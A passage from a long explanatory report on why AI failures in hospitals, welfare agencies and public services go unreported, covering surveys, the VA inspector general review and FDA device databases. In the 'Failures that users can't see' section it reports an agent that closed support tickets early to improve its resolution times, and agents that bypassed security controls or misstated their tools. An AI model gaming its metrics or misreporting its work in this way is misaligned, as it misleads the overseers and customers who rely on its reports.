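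In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) took the second approach for Allegheny County. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. These measures evaluate the decisions staff made with the tool, so they cannot confirm that a particular score was wrong. Other researchers have used case records to test whether screeners caught wrong scores.

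### Language models in agencies

Many American agencies are short of staff, and language models can do some of the reading and writing. Shorey describes a chatbot, built by a Los Angeles nonprofit, that helps case managers navigate benefit rules. One program's handbook alone is 417 pages long. The chatbot draws on material that case managers and designers have approved, and links to the original so that workers can check its answers.

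Some kinds of output are harder for workers to check. San José uses AI to caption public meetings in almost 50 languages, where it previously offered three with human interpreters. That opens the meetings to many more residents and costs less. But a clerk who does not speak Vietnamese cannot spot a mistake in the Vietnamese captions, so a resident would probably have to report it. San Francisco has declined to use such tools because of their errors.

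Shorey also warns that staff can lose the information they need to judge an AI system if it takes over their conversations with the public. New Hampshire is exploring chatbots that would interview both sides in disputed unemployment claims and write a summary for a human reviewer. Allegheny's screeners knew when to doubt a score largely because they had spoken to the caller. A reviewer who sees only a summary may still be able to override the system but have much less basis for doing so. This is plausible, but Shorey is making a prediction rather than reporting a test result.

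Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested language tools on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger, and the researchers used the tools to find notes that recorded progress towards them. The tools could help workers notice gaps, but they missed developments that only a trained social worker would recognise, and practitioners most wanted help with those.

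The team, which included agency staff, used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, because the sensitive notes had to stay on local computers. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be limited to what caseworkers wrote down, as with the records in Toronto.

### Tools that staff chose themselves

Many public employees use AI systems that their leaders never bought. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among the EU workers, 65 percent used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. Across all the countries, about 80 percent of users said it made them more productive.

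Seventy-one percent of frontline staff used generative AI, compared with 64 percent of other staff. Esnaashari and colleagues say the difference was not significant. A gap that size would be unlikely to arise by chance in such a large sample, so it probably shrank when they adjusted for other differences between the groups. For example, South Africans used generative AI the most and were also the most likely to have frontline jobs.

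The survey took place in March 2025, so current use may be higher. It recruited people through an online platform, in English, and did not adjust the results to match each country's workforce. A third of the respondents worked in education and only 6 percent in social welfare and housing. Among the social welfare and housing staff, 49 percent used generative AI, the lowest share of any named profession. Staff in every profession used it mainly for emails, documents and similar office work, and least for working directly with the public.

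The researchers also found that frontline staff were less aware than others of the named guidelines they asked about, though they do not give the figures. Only 8 percent of British respondents had heard of their government's framework for generative AI, more than a year after its publication. Workers who find an error in a tool their employer never approved may also keep quiet, because reporting it would mean admitting that they had used the tool.

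## Why do many AI failures go unreported by the people who see them?

Staff who use an unapproved chatbot have an obvious reason to hide its mistakes, but people also don't report failures of systems their employer bought and told them to use. Some never notice that anything went wrong, and others blame something other than the AI. Even workers who know what happened may expect a report to cause trouble or achieve nothing, so they correct the mistake and carry on.

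### Failures that users can't see

A false alarm is easy to notice because it interrupts somebody. The one at Mount Sinai sent a doctor to check on a patient who was eating a sandwich. If the program had instead missed a very sick patient, no alert would have prompted a visit. Similarly, a garbled sentence in a scribe's note stands out, but an omission like the missing allergy in the invented clinic does not, which is one reason people who review AI drafts miss errors.

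AI agents do more of their work out of sight. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not want or expect. They searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit forums, found 4,367 that described such a failure, and sorted the failures into 23 types. One post described an agent whose owners judged it by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets. It learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed, so its failures would have made its resolution times look better.

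In July and August 2026, the researchers asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to read short scenarios based on the posts. Each person rated five types of failure, on five-point scales, for how serious they were and how easy to notice. People generally thought the more serious types were harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). The average seriousness rating was 4.24 for an agent that bypassed a security control and 1.83 for one that misstated which tools it had.

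If more serious failures are also harder to notice in hospitals and call centers, leadership will hear mostly about the milder ones. The ratings cannot establish that, because participants judged how noticeable a failure would be and did not have to spot one. They may also have considered some failures more serious because they would be hard to catch. More than three quarters of the participants were software engineers or researchers, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure.

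Mittal and colleagues also found that people forget failures they noticed. Before showing any scenarios, they asked each participant to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 failure types. After reading the scenarios, at least one participant recognised each type from experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A manager who asks staff at the end of the month whether they have had trouble with the AI relies on the same kind of unprompted recall.

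### Blaming something other than the AI

Some users don't know that an AI system was involved. Allegheny County's caseworkers never saw the score, and the nurse in the invented clinic saw only a doctor's name on the note. Others know about the system but blame the data, and they may be partly right. When a hospital pharmacy changed its file format and the chatbot could no longer answer questions, a user could fairly have blamed the new files or the chatbot.

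People also blame themselves. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) collects Swiss doctors' accounts of problems with electronic medical records. These systems aren't AI, but the accounts show how a software fault can look like a personal mistake. One doctor prescribed a drug that somebody had already prescribed at 6:50 that morning, and the patient received an overdose. The screen showed only events from 7:00 onwards. The doctor wrote that they had "overlooked" the earlier prescription, but also described the display. A doctor who hadn't thought about the display might have remembered only their own mistake.

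Schwappach and colleagues warn that staff are likely to class an event involving AI as a medication error, which hides the software's part in it. A reporting form with no category for AI makes this more likely. An employer can encourage the same mistake, for example when a call center lowers an agent's quality score for following an AI system's bad suggestion.

### How people learn to keep quiet

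A worker who has correctly identified an AI failure must still decide whether to report it. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. They describe this silence as collective, because employees learn from one another what they can safely say. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they attribute it to employees' beliefs that speaking up will bring trouble and that it will make no difference.

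Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also studying for business degrees. Thirty-four had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and 26 of those said colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. A man at an electronics firm said all his colleagues were frustrated by a system that didn't work properly, but "nobody in Texas is responding". So even when no one reports a fault, many of the staff may have noticed it.

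Many people never test whether speaking up is dangerous. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson studied the rules about speaking up that employees take for granted. A blogger's notes on the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (From the pages, 2012), list five. Employees assume that the boss identifies with the current way of working and will take criticism of it personally. They also believe that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up will harm their careers. Breaking one of these rules may feel out of place more than frightening, which Detert and Edmondson call "a sense of inappropriateness" in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*.

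The rule that people should have solid data before they speak up is especially hard to meet with AI. A nurse who suspects that a risk score misses patients with kidney disease would need the scores and outcomes of many such patients to prove it, and she probably can't get them. She may also have to go over her boss's head to get the fault fixed, since a ward manager seldom has authority over the model.

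Edmondson is best known for the idea of psychological safety, a shared sense that people can ask questions, admit mistakes or raise concerns without being humiliated or punished. In Washington Independent Review of Books' *The Harvard professor talks teamwork, healthy dissent*, she says psychological safety makes it "less heroic to ask a question or admit an error", and adds that the aim is not to have everyone contributing all the time. The idea covers more than complaints about misconduct. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, she notes that employees hold back even suggestions for improving how they work.

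### Is fear or futility the commoner reason?

People seem to stay silent somewhat more often because they believe speaking up will change nothing than because they are afraid. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 percent of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared personal consequences, according to Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015). A separate study of a large multinational found that futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear.

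Milliken and colleagues' interviews seem to contradict this because fear of a negative label came first, but the researchers counted several kinds of fear separately. Of the 40 employees, 12 mentioned labels such as "troublemaker", 11 mentioned damaged relationships, 10 mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation. Futility therefore came slightly ahead of fear of punishment and behind fear of what colleagues would think, though these gaps don't mean much with so few people. A survey that asks only about "personal consequences" may not capture all of these social fears.

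In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, 28.9 percent of respondents did not say they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. A larger share, about 44.5 percent, did not say they were confident that their organisation would address such concerns. For concerns of any kind, Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* reports that 60.29 percent felt safe to speak up, but only 47.59 percent were confident that their organisation would act. These figures describe what staff believe and don't show why any of them stayed silent. Someone who doubts that managers will act may still report a danger.

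The two beliefs may also have different effects. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of earlier research, covering 162 papers according to Psych Safety's piece of the same title. It found that speaking up and holding back are only weakly related, because somebody can raise plenty of issues while keeping quiet about others. Believing that one can make a difference was more closely linked to speaking up, while psychological safety was more closely linked to not holding back. If these links are causal, a hospital that promises not to punish anyone will hear more of what staff were holding back, but may get few extra reports from people who think nobody will fix the scribe.

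Users can learn from experience that reporting is futile. Some of Allegheny's screeners stopped trying to explain their overrides because the replies they got seemed only to defend the score. For *Beyond the report* (2026), Beecham, Brady and colleagues interviewed 14 clinicians at a British maternity unit. A midwife who often put recommendations in her incident reports said, "I don't ever recall getting any response back from that".

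### Fixing the problem and moving on

Many workers never consider whether to report a problem, because they have already worked around it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) is based on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine American hospitals. The researchers saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were what the paper calls problems, such as missing medicines, information or equipment that stopped a nurse from doing a task. In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what she needed to do to continue caring for the patient. Only 7 percent of responses drew anyone's attention to the cause, even counting those where the nurse simply told a manager or the department responsible.

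In one case, a night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. This solved her problem in a few minutes, but the people who supplied the linen did not learn that they had sent too little, and the other unit might now run short. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause, if only by telling someone who can look into it.

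Seven of the nine nurses who discussed working around obstacles said they felt gratified when they succeeded. When nurses needed help, they often asked someone they were close to rather than the person best able to fix the cause, partly to protect their reputation for coping. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that the most experienced nurses were especially good at quick fixes, and quotes Tucker as saying there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

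A skilled workaround hides a fault because it removes the evidence. The patient gets the right care, the task appears complete, and whoever caused the problem has no reason to change anything. An AI system can even get credit for the worker's corrections. Suppose an AI scribe leaves something important out of 10 of every 100 notes. Staff on one ward catch eight of the omissions before filing the notes, while staff on a busier ward catch three. An auditor who checks only the filed notes will find two faults on the first ward and seven on the second, and may conclude that the scribe works better on the first.

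Tucker and Edmondson's study is more than 20 years old and did not involve AI. One intensive care unit accounted for about a third of the hours. But the researchers had chosen eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor staff are unlikely to explain the results. Users of AI agents behave similarly. When one of Mittal and colleagues' participants found that an agent had changed more than requested, the participant discarded the changes and did the job by hand. This person rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

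### Extra reasons to keep quiet about AI

Leaders who have spent months persuading staff to adopt a system may hear a failure report as opposition to it. Melissa Beebe said this happened with nurses' questions about the BioButton. Employees who raised the alarm about an earlier, non-AI system, Canada's Phoenix pay system, were told they weren't being "team players", according to Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work*. Phoenix cost the federal government $1.5 billion after it went wrong.

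People who report a problem with an AI system also reveal what they did with its output. A manager may ask why they overrode a correct recommendation, or why they followed a wrong one without checking it. Both worries have come up in practice. Allegheny screeners did not want to seem to be avoiding their tool, and call center agents could face discipline for following automated scripts. Requiring a person to approve every output makes this worse, because a doctor who reports that an AI scribe left an allergy out of a note he signed is also reporting that he missed the omission.

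Health workers already worry about the consequences of reporting ordinary incidents. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which more than 60 percent of staff at university hospitals said that reporting an incident might lead to disciplinary action. In another study it cites, a fifth of users of reporting software did not trust it to keep them anonymous.

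Workers who hide their use of AI have even more to lose by reporting an error. In the survey of public employees described earlier, far more EU workers used generative AI than said their organisation had adopted AI. Secret use explains only part of the difference, because some employers tolerate tools they haven't formally adopted, and some workers may not know what their employer has adopted. Suppose a caseworker pastes her notes into a public chatbot and it puts the wrong date in a letter to a court. To report the error, she would have to admit that she had sent a family's confidential details to an outside company. She would probably correct the letter and say nothing. The agency then couldn't warn her colleagues, who may be using the same chatbot.

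Fear of losing their jobs could make workers report fewer AI failures or more. A call center agent might keep quiet because a complaint about the bot would look self-serving, or because her corrections could help improve the system that replaces her. But she might also report every mistake to show that the company still needs people. At Commonwealth Bank, staff who heard that a voice bot would replace some of them quickly told their union that calls were rising. The evidence for all these motives comes from individual accounts and surveys of attitudes, so it can't show how many failure reports the motives prevent.

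### Whom Swiss doctors told

Schwappach and colleagues measured how often doctors reported software problems, although not problems with AI. In December 2024, they invited 20,245 members of a Swiss doctors' association to take a survey, and 1,933 completed it. Of these, 398 said that an incident with their record system had put patient safety at risk in the previous four weeks. The researchers asked these doctors whom they had told.

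| What the doctor did | Share |
|---|---|
| Told colleagues | 41.0% |
| Told a supervisor | 34.7% |
| Used the incident reporting system | 32.2% |
| Told the IT department or the supplier | 25.6% |
| Made no formal report, either through the reporting system or to IT | 49.7% |
| Told nobody | 17.6% |

A conversation with a colleague can protect the next patient, but the hospital has no record of it. One doctor complained that "a culture of silence prevents any criticism of the EMR". Some problems may also go unreported because they are harder to recognise as the software's fault. Doctors formally reported 70.5 percent of incidents involving crashes and other reliability problems, but only 36.9 percent of those in which someone had selected the wrong patient and 29.7 percent of those involving a confusing screen. A doctor who orders a scan for the wrong patient may blame herself rather than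 the software. A crash also stops work until somebody calls IT, so doctors have to report it to get it fixed.

Many AI failures are more like the confusing screen, since a scribe that omits an allergy keeps working. If doctors treat these failures the same way, most would never reach a formal channel. The survey may overstate the share of incidents doctors report, because it could count only those they had noticed and connected with the software. But fewer than one in ten invited doctors completed it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety or unusually annoyed with their software.

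### When saying nothing makes sense

Reporting every failure would take more time than nurses have. Tucker and Edmondson's figures imply about six and a half failures in an eight-hour shift, so if each report took ten minutes, a nurse would spend more than an hour on them. The nurses in the study were already losing an average of 33 minutes a shift to coping with failures. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes, to finish caring for their patients. The maternity staff in Beecham and colleagues' study complained of complicated forms, trouble logging in and no protected time for reporting. A shorter form would help, but most missing supplies and clumsy sentences still wouldn't be worth a report each.

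So a nurse can reasonably keep quiet about most trivial faults, but she has to judge what is trivial from the cases she has seen herself. The maternity staff often didn't report near misses when the outcome was good, although the same fault might harm the next patient. Familiarity may also make failures seem less important. In Mittal and colleagues' study, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than did people who hadn't experienced it but thought it could happen. Those who had experienced it may have learned that they could manage it, or got used to it.

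Suppose 30 nurses at a hospital each correct one omission by the same AI scribe every month. After a year, each nurse has seen 12 omissions, all harmless because she caught them, and has no strong reason to spend ten minutes on a form to report them. Nobody at the hospital knows that the scribe has made at least 360 omissions.

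## Do filed reports reach the people who can change or stop the system?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest medical system, and its patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. In 2025, VA staff were using two AI chat tools to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. Inspectors searched the reporting system for mentions of AI and found none.

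The search was part of the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026). The review is the strongest evidence so far on whether reports of AI failures reach anyone who can act on them, because it covers a whole health system and examines the leaders' decisions as well as the reports.

### Two chat tools and no reports

The department built one of the tools, VA GPT, and the other is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff may use both with patient information, so a doctor can paste in the transcript of a visit, ask for a note and copy the result into the patient's record. The department could not measure how often staff did this. But two employees had built an app for sharing prompts, the instructions that people type into a chat tool, and 79 of the 135 prompts in it were clinical. Most of the clinical prompts were for writing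 notes.

The tools very likely made some mistakes. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5 percent rate of hallucinations, or statements the AI had made up. The study classed 44 percent of these as major because they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The tools in that study also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences containing relevant clinical information. With regular use across a system as large as the VA, some serious mistakes must have occurred, though staff may have caught them before filing the notes.

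The review does not list the search terms, so the inspectors might have missed a report that mentioned only "Copilot". They interviewed leaders rather than the doctors and nurses who used the tools. They describe no case in which a chat tool harmed a patient, but they found that the department could not have known whether any had occurred.

Part of the problem was the reporting form, whose drop-down list of causes didn't include AI. The VA's National Center for Patient Safety asked to have it added in 2025, but the VA shares the system with the Defense Health Agency, which runs military health care, and the request had not led to a formal decision. A patient safety manager might instead choose a category that fitted what happened to the patient and never mention the AI. "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet," the center's AI lead told the inspectors. Nobody could identify these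 cases from the medical records either, because the records didn't mark which notes an AI tool had written.

### Why the usual safeguards did not apply

The VA was also piloting an ambient scribe, which it classified as "high-impact". That federal category requires testing before use, continued monitoring, staff training and feedback from users. The VA did not classify the chat tools this way, although most of the clinical prompts that staff shared did much the same job as the scribe.

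VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". As the inspectors acknowledge, this was consistent with a White House instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and it got useful tools to staff quickly. But the department made individual users responsible without giving them a way to pass on what they learned.

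The teams that introduced the tools did not consult the patient safety center. The center's AI lead had managed to get one meeting with the health system's digital office, but other attempts to make contact had not led to a joint working group.

Staff could discuss the tools in an online forum called "VA GPT feedback & discussion", run by the department's chief AI officer. Over 90 days, the forum had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies. (The number of people using the tools themselves is unknown.) The review does not describe what they wrote, so the posts may have been mostly tips and questions. Still, a doctor who wanted to complain about a bad draft would naturally do it there, and a post in the forum did not become a safety report.

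### What the department has done since

In January 2026, before issuing its final report, the VA Office of Inspector General warned the head of the health system that the system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI (*Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI leaders then gave the patient safety center a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The center has since supplied safety information for the launch of new AI tools, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise AI-related events.

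John Bartrum, the under secretary for health, responded to the final report's three recommendations in May. He agreed "in principle" to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed. He agreed outright to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to those tools and to include AI risks in existing safety programs. The target date for all three is April 2027.

Bartrum left in July after less than seven months in the job, without giving a specific reason, and an acting successor took over (Kime, 2026, *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*). That month, the VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as open. The January memo evidently got people in different offices talking, but by summer the changes that would let a nurse's report show up as an AI failure were still only planned.

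### Few reports elsewhere

Pennsylvania collects safety reports from hospitals statewide in one database. The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) took a preliminary look at a limited sample and found very few reports that named AI as a cause. In most of the sample, AI had helped prevent or detect a problem. For example, software spotted findings on scans that a person had missed, or warned that a patient was about to get out of bed, though staff often arrived too late to prevent the fall. In one of the few reports that blamed AI, a new program produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one.

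AI's successes in Pennsylvania's hospitals are easier to report than its failures, though it may still prevent more harm than it causes. When software catches something a radiologist missed, somebody can compare the two results and will probably mention the software. If both miss it, nobody has anything to report until the patient becomes ill, and whoever reports it may then blame only the radiologist. The Patient Safety Authority warns that staff may not know a device uses AI, or may describe an event without saying so. It asks them to write "AI" and the product's name in the report, which is easy but helps only if they realise AI was involved.

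In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began an investigation into ambient scribes in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says hospitals are adopting scribes faster than people are coming to understand the risks. It also reports signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. These are HSSIB's reasons for investigating, and it expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

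HSSIB had found a similar gap, unrelated to AI, when it investigated the online forms that patients use to contact their family doctors. National reporting systems held few incidents, yet patients and staff described harm from missed and delayed care, including a late cancer diagnosis, according to Clinical Services Journal's *HSSIB highlights patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools*. Staff admitted that they hadn't always reported these cases, so a national database can show few incidents even when people in the clinics are worried. HSSIB learned of the harm by running focus groups and contacting 16 practices.

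Safety managers may not know about many more AI errors than the databases record. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35 percent were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey is small, and ECRI used it to encourage people to report AI errors to its own network. But if many of the people responsible for safety cannot tell whether an AI system has made an error, a lack of reports to them is poor evidence that it has made none.

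### What device reports leave out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, mostly to catch failures that could kill or seriously injure someone. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how well the database works for devices that use AI. They linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These may not be the worst devices, since their makers may have been more careful about reporting. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which used a different sample, similarly found reports for only 36 devices, about 5 percent of those it examined.

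None of the reports that Babic and colleagues read gave the location of the event, 73 percent did not record whether the person reporting it was a health professional, and 32 percent had no date. These gaps are serious for an AI system because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. If several reports came from one clinic with old scanners, an analyst could not tell.

Some problems are never reported. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool meant to help emergency staff decide which patients to see first. The doctors find it useless and ignore it. They don't report a malfunction, because the tool is running and they haven't been relying on it, so the manufacturer has nothing to send to the FDA. Lebovitz and colleagues observed something close to this among breast radiologists, who opened the AI results and set nearly all of them aside. The hospital kept paying for a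 tool that the radiologists thought was a waste of their time, and a regulator reading the database would have found no record of the problem.

Recalls offer a way to test whether a lack of reports means a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 903 AI devices against the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source about 826 of the devices, but these included 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. A regulator who waited for a report or notice would therefore have missed about half of the recalled devices.

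The absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Only 2.7 percent of the devices that appeared in none of the sources had a recall, compared with 27 percent of the 77 that appeared in at least one. Part of that difference is circular, because a manufacturer that recalls a device may also have to publish a notice, which could itself put the device in a source. Some devices without reports may also have had few users, so the evidence is even weaker when nobody knows how widely people use a device.

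### Filed under the wrong label

An accurate report can still be almost impossible to find. If the nurse in the invented clinic files the missing allergy as a "documentation error", a manager who searches for "AI" or for the scribe's name will not find the report.

Regulators' databases have this problem on a larger scale. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search for AI-related events in several countries. The search required screening reports by hand because the standard system for naming devices has no codes for AI. Software tested for reading the reports was not accurate enough.

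Labels can also make a device look worse than it is. Babic and colleagues found two reports labeled as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but neither gave any reason to think the monitor was responsible. In another case, a patient received a falsely reassuring result from a heart scan analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer labeled this an injury, which described what had happened to the patient but not the cause. It then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake, not the software.

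*From model failure to system harm* proposes that each report should identify the product and its version, what the system was given, what it produced and what the user did next. These details would make it far easier to distinguish what the software contributed to a problem from what the user did. But the report would take longer to fill in, and staff already find reporting forms too complicated. A hospital could save some of that time by having the software attach the version and the output automatically, so the nurse would need to write only what went wrong.

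### Sent to the wrong department

An unrelated case in the Patient Safety Authority's newsletter shows how quickly a problem can be fixed when it reaches the right people. At about 10 p.m. one Sunday, a nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving heart monitor alarms. She told her unit director, tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none worked. She assigned a nurse to watch the monitor and checked with the nursing supervisor. No other unit had reported a problem, because nobody there had noticed that the alarms had stopped. She told the clinical engineers that the failure affected the whole hospital, and they restarted the system. The pagers were receiving alarms again by 12:30 a.m.

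The pagers had failed completely, and the engineers clearly had the authority to restart them. With an AI scribe, it may be unclear who is responsible for fixing a failure. Suppose the nurse reports the missing allergy to the IT help desk. A technician checks that the scribe is running, finds no fault and closes the ticket. If the nurse tells the patient safety office instead, an investigator may remind the doctor to read his notes more carefully. The technician and the investigator have each dealt with the part they are responsible for, but neither has told the clinical safety officer or the supplier, who could change the scribe.

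Reports may also go to different places. In the Swiss survey described earlier, some doctors used the reporting system, while others told IT or the supplier. If the recipients don't share these reports with each other, each will see only some of them and may mistake a repeated failure for an isolated one.

Sometimes no department reads the reports. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) uses software to help decide disability claims. The software follows fixed rules and is not AI, but staff can override its warnings and calculations, and VBA designed the override process partly to collect feedback for improving the software. VBA assigned its quality teams to review overrides in 2018 but had dropped the task by July 2020, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026).

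Staff kept recording overrides, an estimated 50,800 in six months of 2024. From a sample of 244, the inspectors estimated that about 9,900 were unjustified or badly explained. But their figures imply that staff were right to override the software about nine times in ten. An earlier inspection had found that one of the software's calculators produced inaccurate dates, so some of these overrides probably pointed to faults the department could have fixed. Regular review would also have caught the staff who overrode correct warnings. The VA has since developed a dashboard for monitoring overrides, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

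### Softened on the way up

Even if a report reaches the right department, the people at the top seldom read it in full. No chief executive can read 180,000 reports a year, so managers at each level summarise what they receive. The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that information changes as it moves up a hierarchy. Officials have to leave things out, and they have reason to play down whatever reflects badly on them because their superiors influence their careers.

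If managers at four levels each leave out a quarter of the important information they receive, only about 32 percent reaches the top. The wording can change too. In the invented clinic, the nurse writes that the scribe left out a penicillin allergy and that she stopped the first dose. Her manager's monthly summary lists "one documentation omission, no harm". The hospital's quarterly safety report mentions "minor documentation issues during the scribe rollout", and the board learns that the rollout is on schedule and that staff are providing useful feedback. Nobody has lied, but the board has no reason to ask about the scribe.

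Downs and Tullock wrote about bureaucracies in general, and the VA review did not follow individual reports up the hierarchy, so it is hard to say how often this happens to reports about AI. A good summary can also help. Ten brief complaints may mean little to a director until somebody points out that they all concern the same software update.

Downs suggested that leaders could protect themselves by using outside sources, giving different units overlapping responsibilities, or bypassing the middle levels and asking people directly. The VA's inspectors served as an outside source. The patient safety center's AI lead had been unable to set up a working group with the people running the chat tools. The inspectors interviewed leaders from both the center and the AI teams, finished their interviews on December 10, and sent a draft of the January memo to the health system's leadership less than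 four weeks later. Most hospitals have no inspector general to do this.

### From 1,000 failures to 12 reports

This example uses invented rates to combine the losses before and after filing. Suppose an AI scribe makes 1,000 mistakes that matter in a year.

| Step | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe makes a mistake | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 50% | 500 |
| They realise that the scribe was responsible | 40% | 200 |
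| They file a report | 20% | 40 |
| Someone labels it as an AI problem | 30% | 12 |

A manager who searches for AI problems finds 12 reports, or 1.2 percent of the failures. Some of those 12 may still go to the wrong department or be lost when reports are summarized.

Surveys of health workers suggest that a filing rate this low is plausible. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined studies from many places and found that about 45 percent of health workers had encountered a harmful event involving a medical device, while about 17 percent had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different groups of studies, which varied widely. Someone who reported only one event out of ten would still count among the 17 percent, so the share of events reported could be considerably lower than these figures suggest.

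The same 12 reports could come from a much safer scribe. If a second hospital's scribe makes only 100 mistakes, but staff notice, report and label 12 percent of them, the manager there will also find 12 reports. Comparing the totals would wrongly suggest that the two scribes are equally safe. If the second hospital then trains its staff to report more mistakes, its scribe will look worse than the first hospital's.

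If the first hospital's form has no AI category and nobody writes "AI" in the description, the manager will find zero reports, even though 40 are filed under other headings. She would also find zero if the scribe had made no mistakes, or if nobody had noticed any. She therefore can't tell from a count of zero whether the tool is safe or the reporting system is failing to pick up the tool's mistakes.

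The difference affects what a new category can achieve. In the example, raising the share of correctly labeled reports from 30 to 90 percent would give the manager 36 reports instead of 12, but she would still not hear about the other 964 failures. At the VA, the inspectors looked for any mention of AI, so the missing category cannot by itself explain why they found none. Either staff were not filing reports about the chat tools, or their reports left out the tools' role. Adding AI to the list may prompt some staff to think of it, but the department will also need the training it has promised.

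A hospital can find out some of this without waiting for a patient to be harmed. The nurse with the silent pager sent a test message and saw it didn't arrive. A safety officer could file a clearly marked test report about the scribe, then check which label it receives, which department opens it and whether anyone who can change the scribe sees it.

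## When leaders do hear of a problem, what decides whether they act?

In the few well-documented cases, leaders acted on complaints when they had little at stake, but those who had committed themselves to a system held out until a court or tribunal became involved. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI sepsis alert within four weeks of admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses had complained that it went off too often. Australia's government kept raising automated welfare debts for almost three years after the errors in them became national news. The evidence of a problem was much stronger in Australia, but the government had promised large savings from the scheme and had defended it in public.

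Two of these cases did not involve AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied fixed arithmetic, and the British Post Office's Horizon software was an accounting system. They are useful because public inquiries obtained internal emails, minutes and legal advice, which outsiders seldom see for an AI system.

### Robodebt

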